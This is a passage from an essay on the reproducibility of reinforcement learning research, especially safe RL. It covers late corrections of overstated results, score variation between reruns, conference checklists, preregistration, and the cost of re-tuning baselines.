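On a more relaxed view, a weak comparison does little lasting harm, because other groups will rerun any method that matters and find out how good it is. Good evidence supports this. Later work corrected claims about metric learning, and the Safety Gym experiments overturned the early result for CPO. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several widely cited improvements on the Atari games vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for uncertainty. Ellington and colleagues list similar corrections elsewhere. In one, simpler methods could often outperform six of the seven neural recommendation systems that researchers managed to reproduce. In another, none of seven deep learning models beat simple baselines at predicting how changes to genes affect cells.

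But the corrections came late. The low numbers for the contrastive loss dated from 2016, and the equal comparison didn't appear until 2020. Meanwhile, researchers built on methods with little real advantage and published explanations for gains that mostly didn't exist. A four-year delay matters more for a safety method, because people may already be relying on it. Corrections also don't always reach later papers. At least one paper from 2024 still repeats the original claim about CPO.

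Scores for the same method can keep differing between papers even as more results are published. Gorsane and colleagues collected published scores for QMIX and found large differences between papers on the same StarCraft map. Some differences remained among papers that used the same game version and training time. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) found that QMIX scores still varied widely in papers from 2022, except on the easiest maps.

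A single rerun is weak evidence. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* repeated five of its own training runs. Return differed by as much as 47% between a run and its repeat, and in four of the five pairs one run's cost was at some point more than double the other's. Jordan and colleagues showed that identifying the best of several similar methods can take hundreds of runs or more. Reruns can therefore expose a large false advantage, like those in metric learning, but they will rarely settle whether a difference of a few per cent is real. Researchers also tend to rerun methods that have become popular, so a claim about an obscure method may never be tested again.

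### What checklists, preregistration and reruns have changed

Since 2019, NeurIPS has asked researchers to fill in a reproducibility checklist. In the version attached to *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the conference asks for scripts that reproduce every result, including those of the baselines. But researchers may answer "no", and reviewers can't normally reject a paper just because its code is missing. In the version attached to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the conference still doesn't require code, but it requires "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility".

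None of the surveys compares papers from before and after the checklist, so its effect is hard to judge. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a public collection of recorded experiments, described thorough repeatability as still rare five years after the checklist began, partly because researchers stop maintaining their code. Earlier advice also had little visible effect. One of the researchers behind the security survey published a list of benchmarking errors online in 2010, but the share of possible flaws that papers committed or left unclear was 30% in both 2010 and 2015. The share of papers that failed to test everything they claimed did fall, from six in 16 to none in 34.

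Gorsane and colleagues proposed a fuller protocol in September 2022, with ten training runs per method, equal tuning budgets, and a compulsory set of tasks chosen by the designers of each test suite. Singh and colleagues then examined 29 papers from April to December of that year and found that most of the old problems remained. For example, 63% reported the number of evaluation runs, down from 75% in 2021. These findings are weak evidence about the protocol's effect, since many of the papers must have been finished before it appeared. With only 29 papers, the 12-point drop could also easily be chance.

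A checklist also can't make a comparison fair. Wagner and colleagues supply a single command that reruns all their baselines with five seeds, which is more than most teams offer, but running it repeats the comparison exactly as they set it up, including the default settings. The checklist in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is more useful here because it includes questions about how the researchers tuned the baselines and whether they reported violations separately from reward.

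Preregistration means publishing the plan of an experiment before running it. It prevents selective reporting, and it could also get null results published if conferences accepted papers based on their plans. It would help with weak baselines only if the plan covered their tuning. Reveron-Fonseca's maze experiment shows that listing every run in advance is practical for a small study, but there seems to be no evidence yet on whether preregistration changes the results of a whole field.

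Independent reruns have the best record, and some need almost no computing. Gorsane and colleagues could show how the choice of maps affects results only because the original researchers had published the result of every run. If safe RL papers published the return and cost of every run, anyone could test how much a ranking depends on the chosen tasks, seeds or cost limit.

Correcting for under-tuned baselines does require new runs, but these are now feasible. At the speed of the main CRAX comparison, giving each of its eight methods 16 tuning trials in all 24 settings would take 3,072 runs, or a little over three weeks on one chip. Gronauer did a smaller search over settings in 2022. A group that repeated such a search every few years, and included the methods reported as best in recent papers, could measure progress in safe RL directly.
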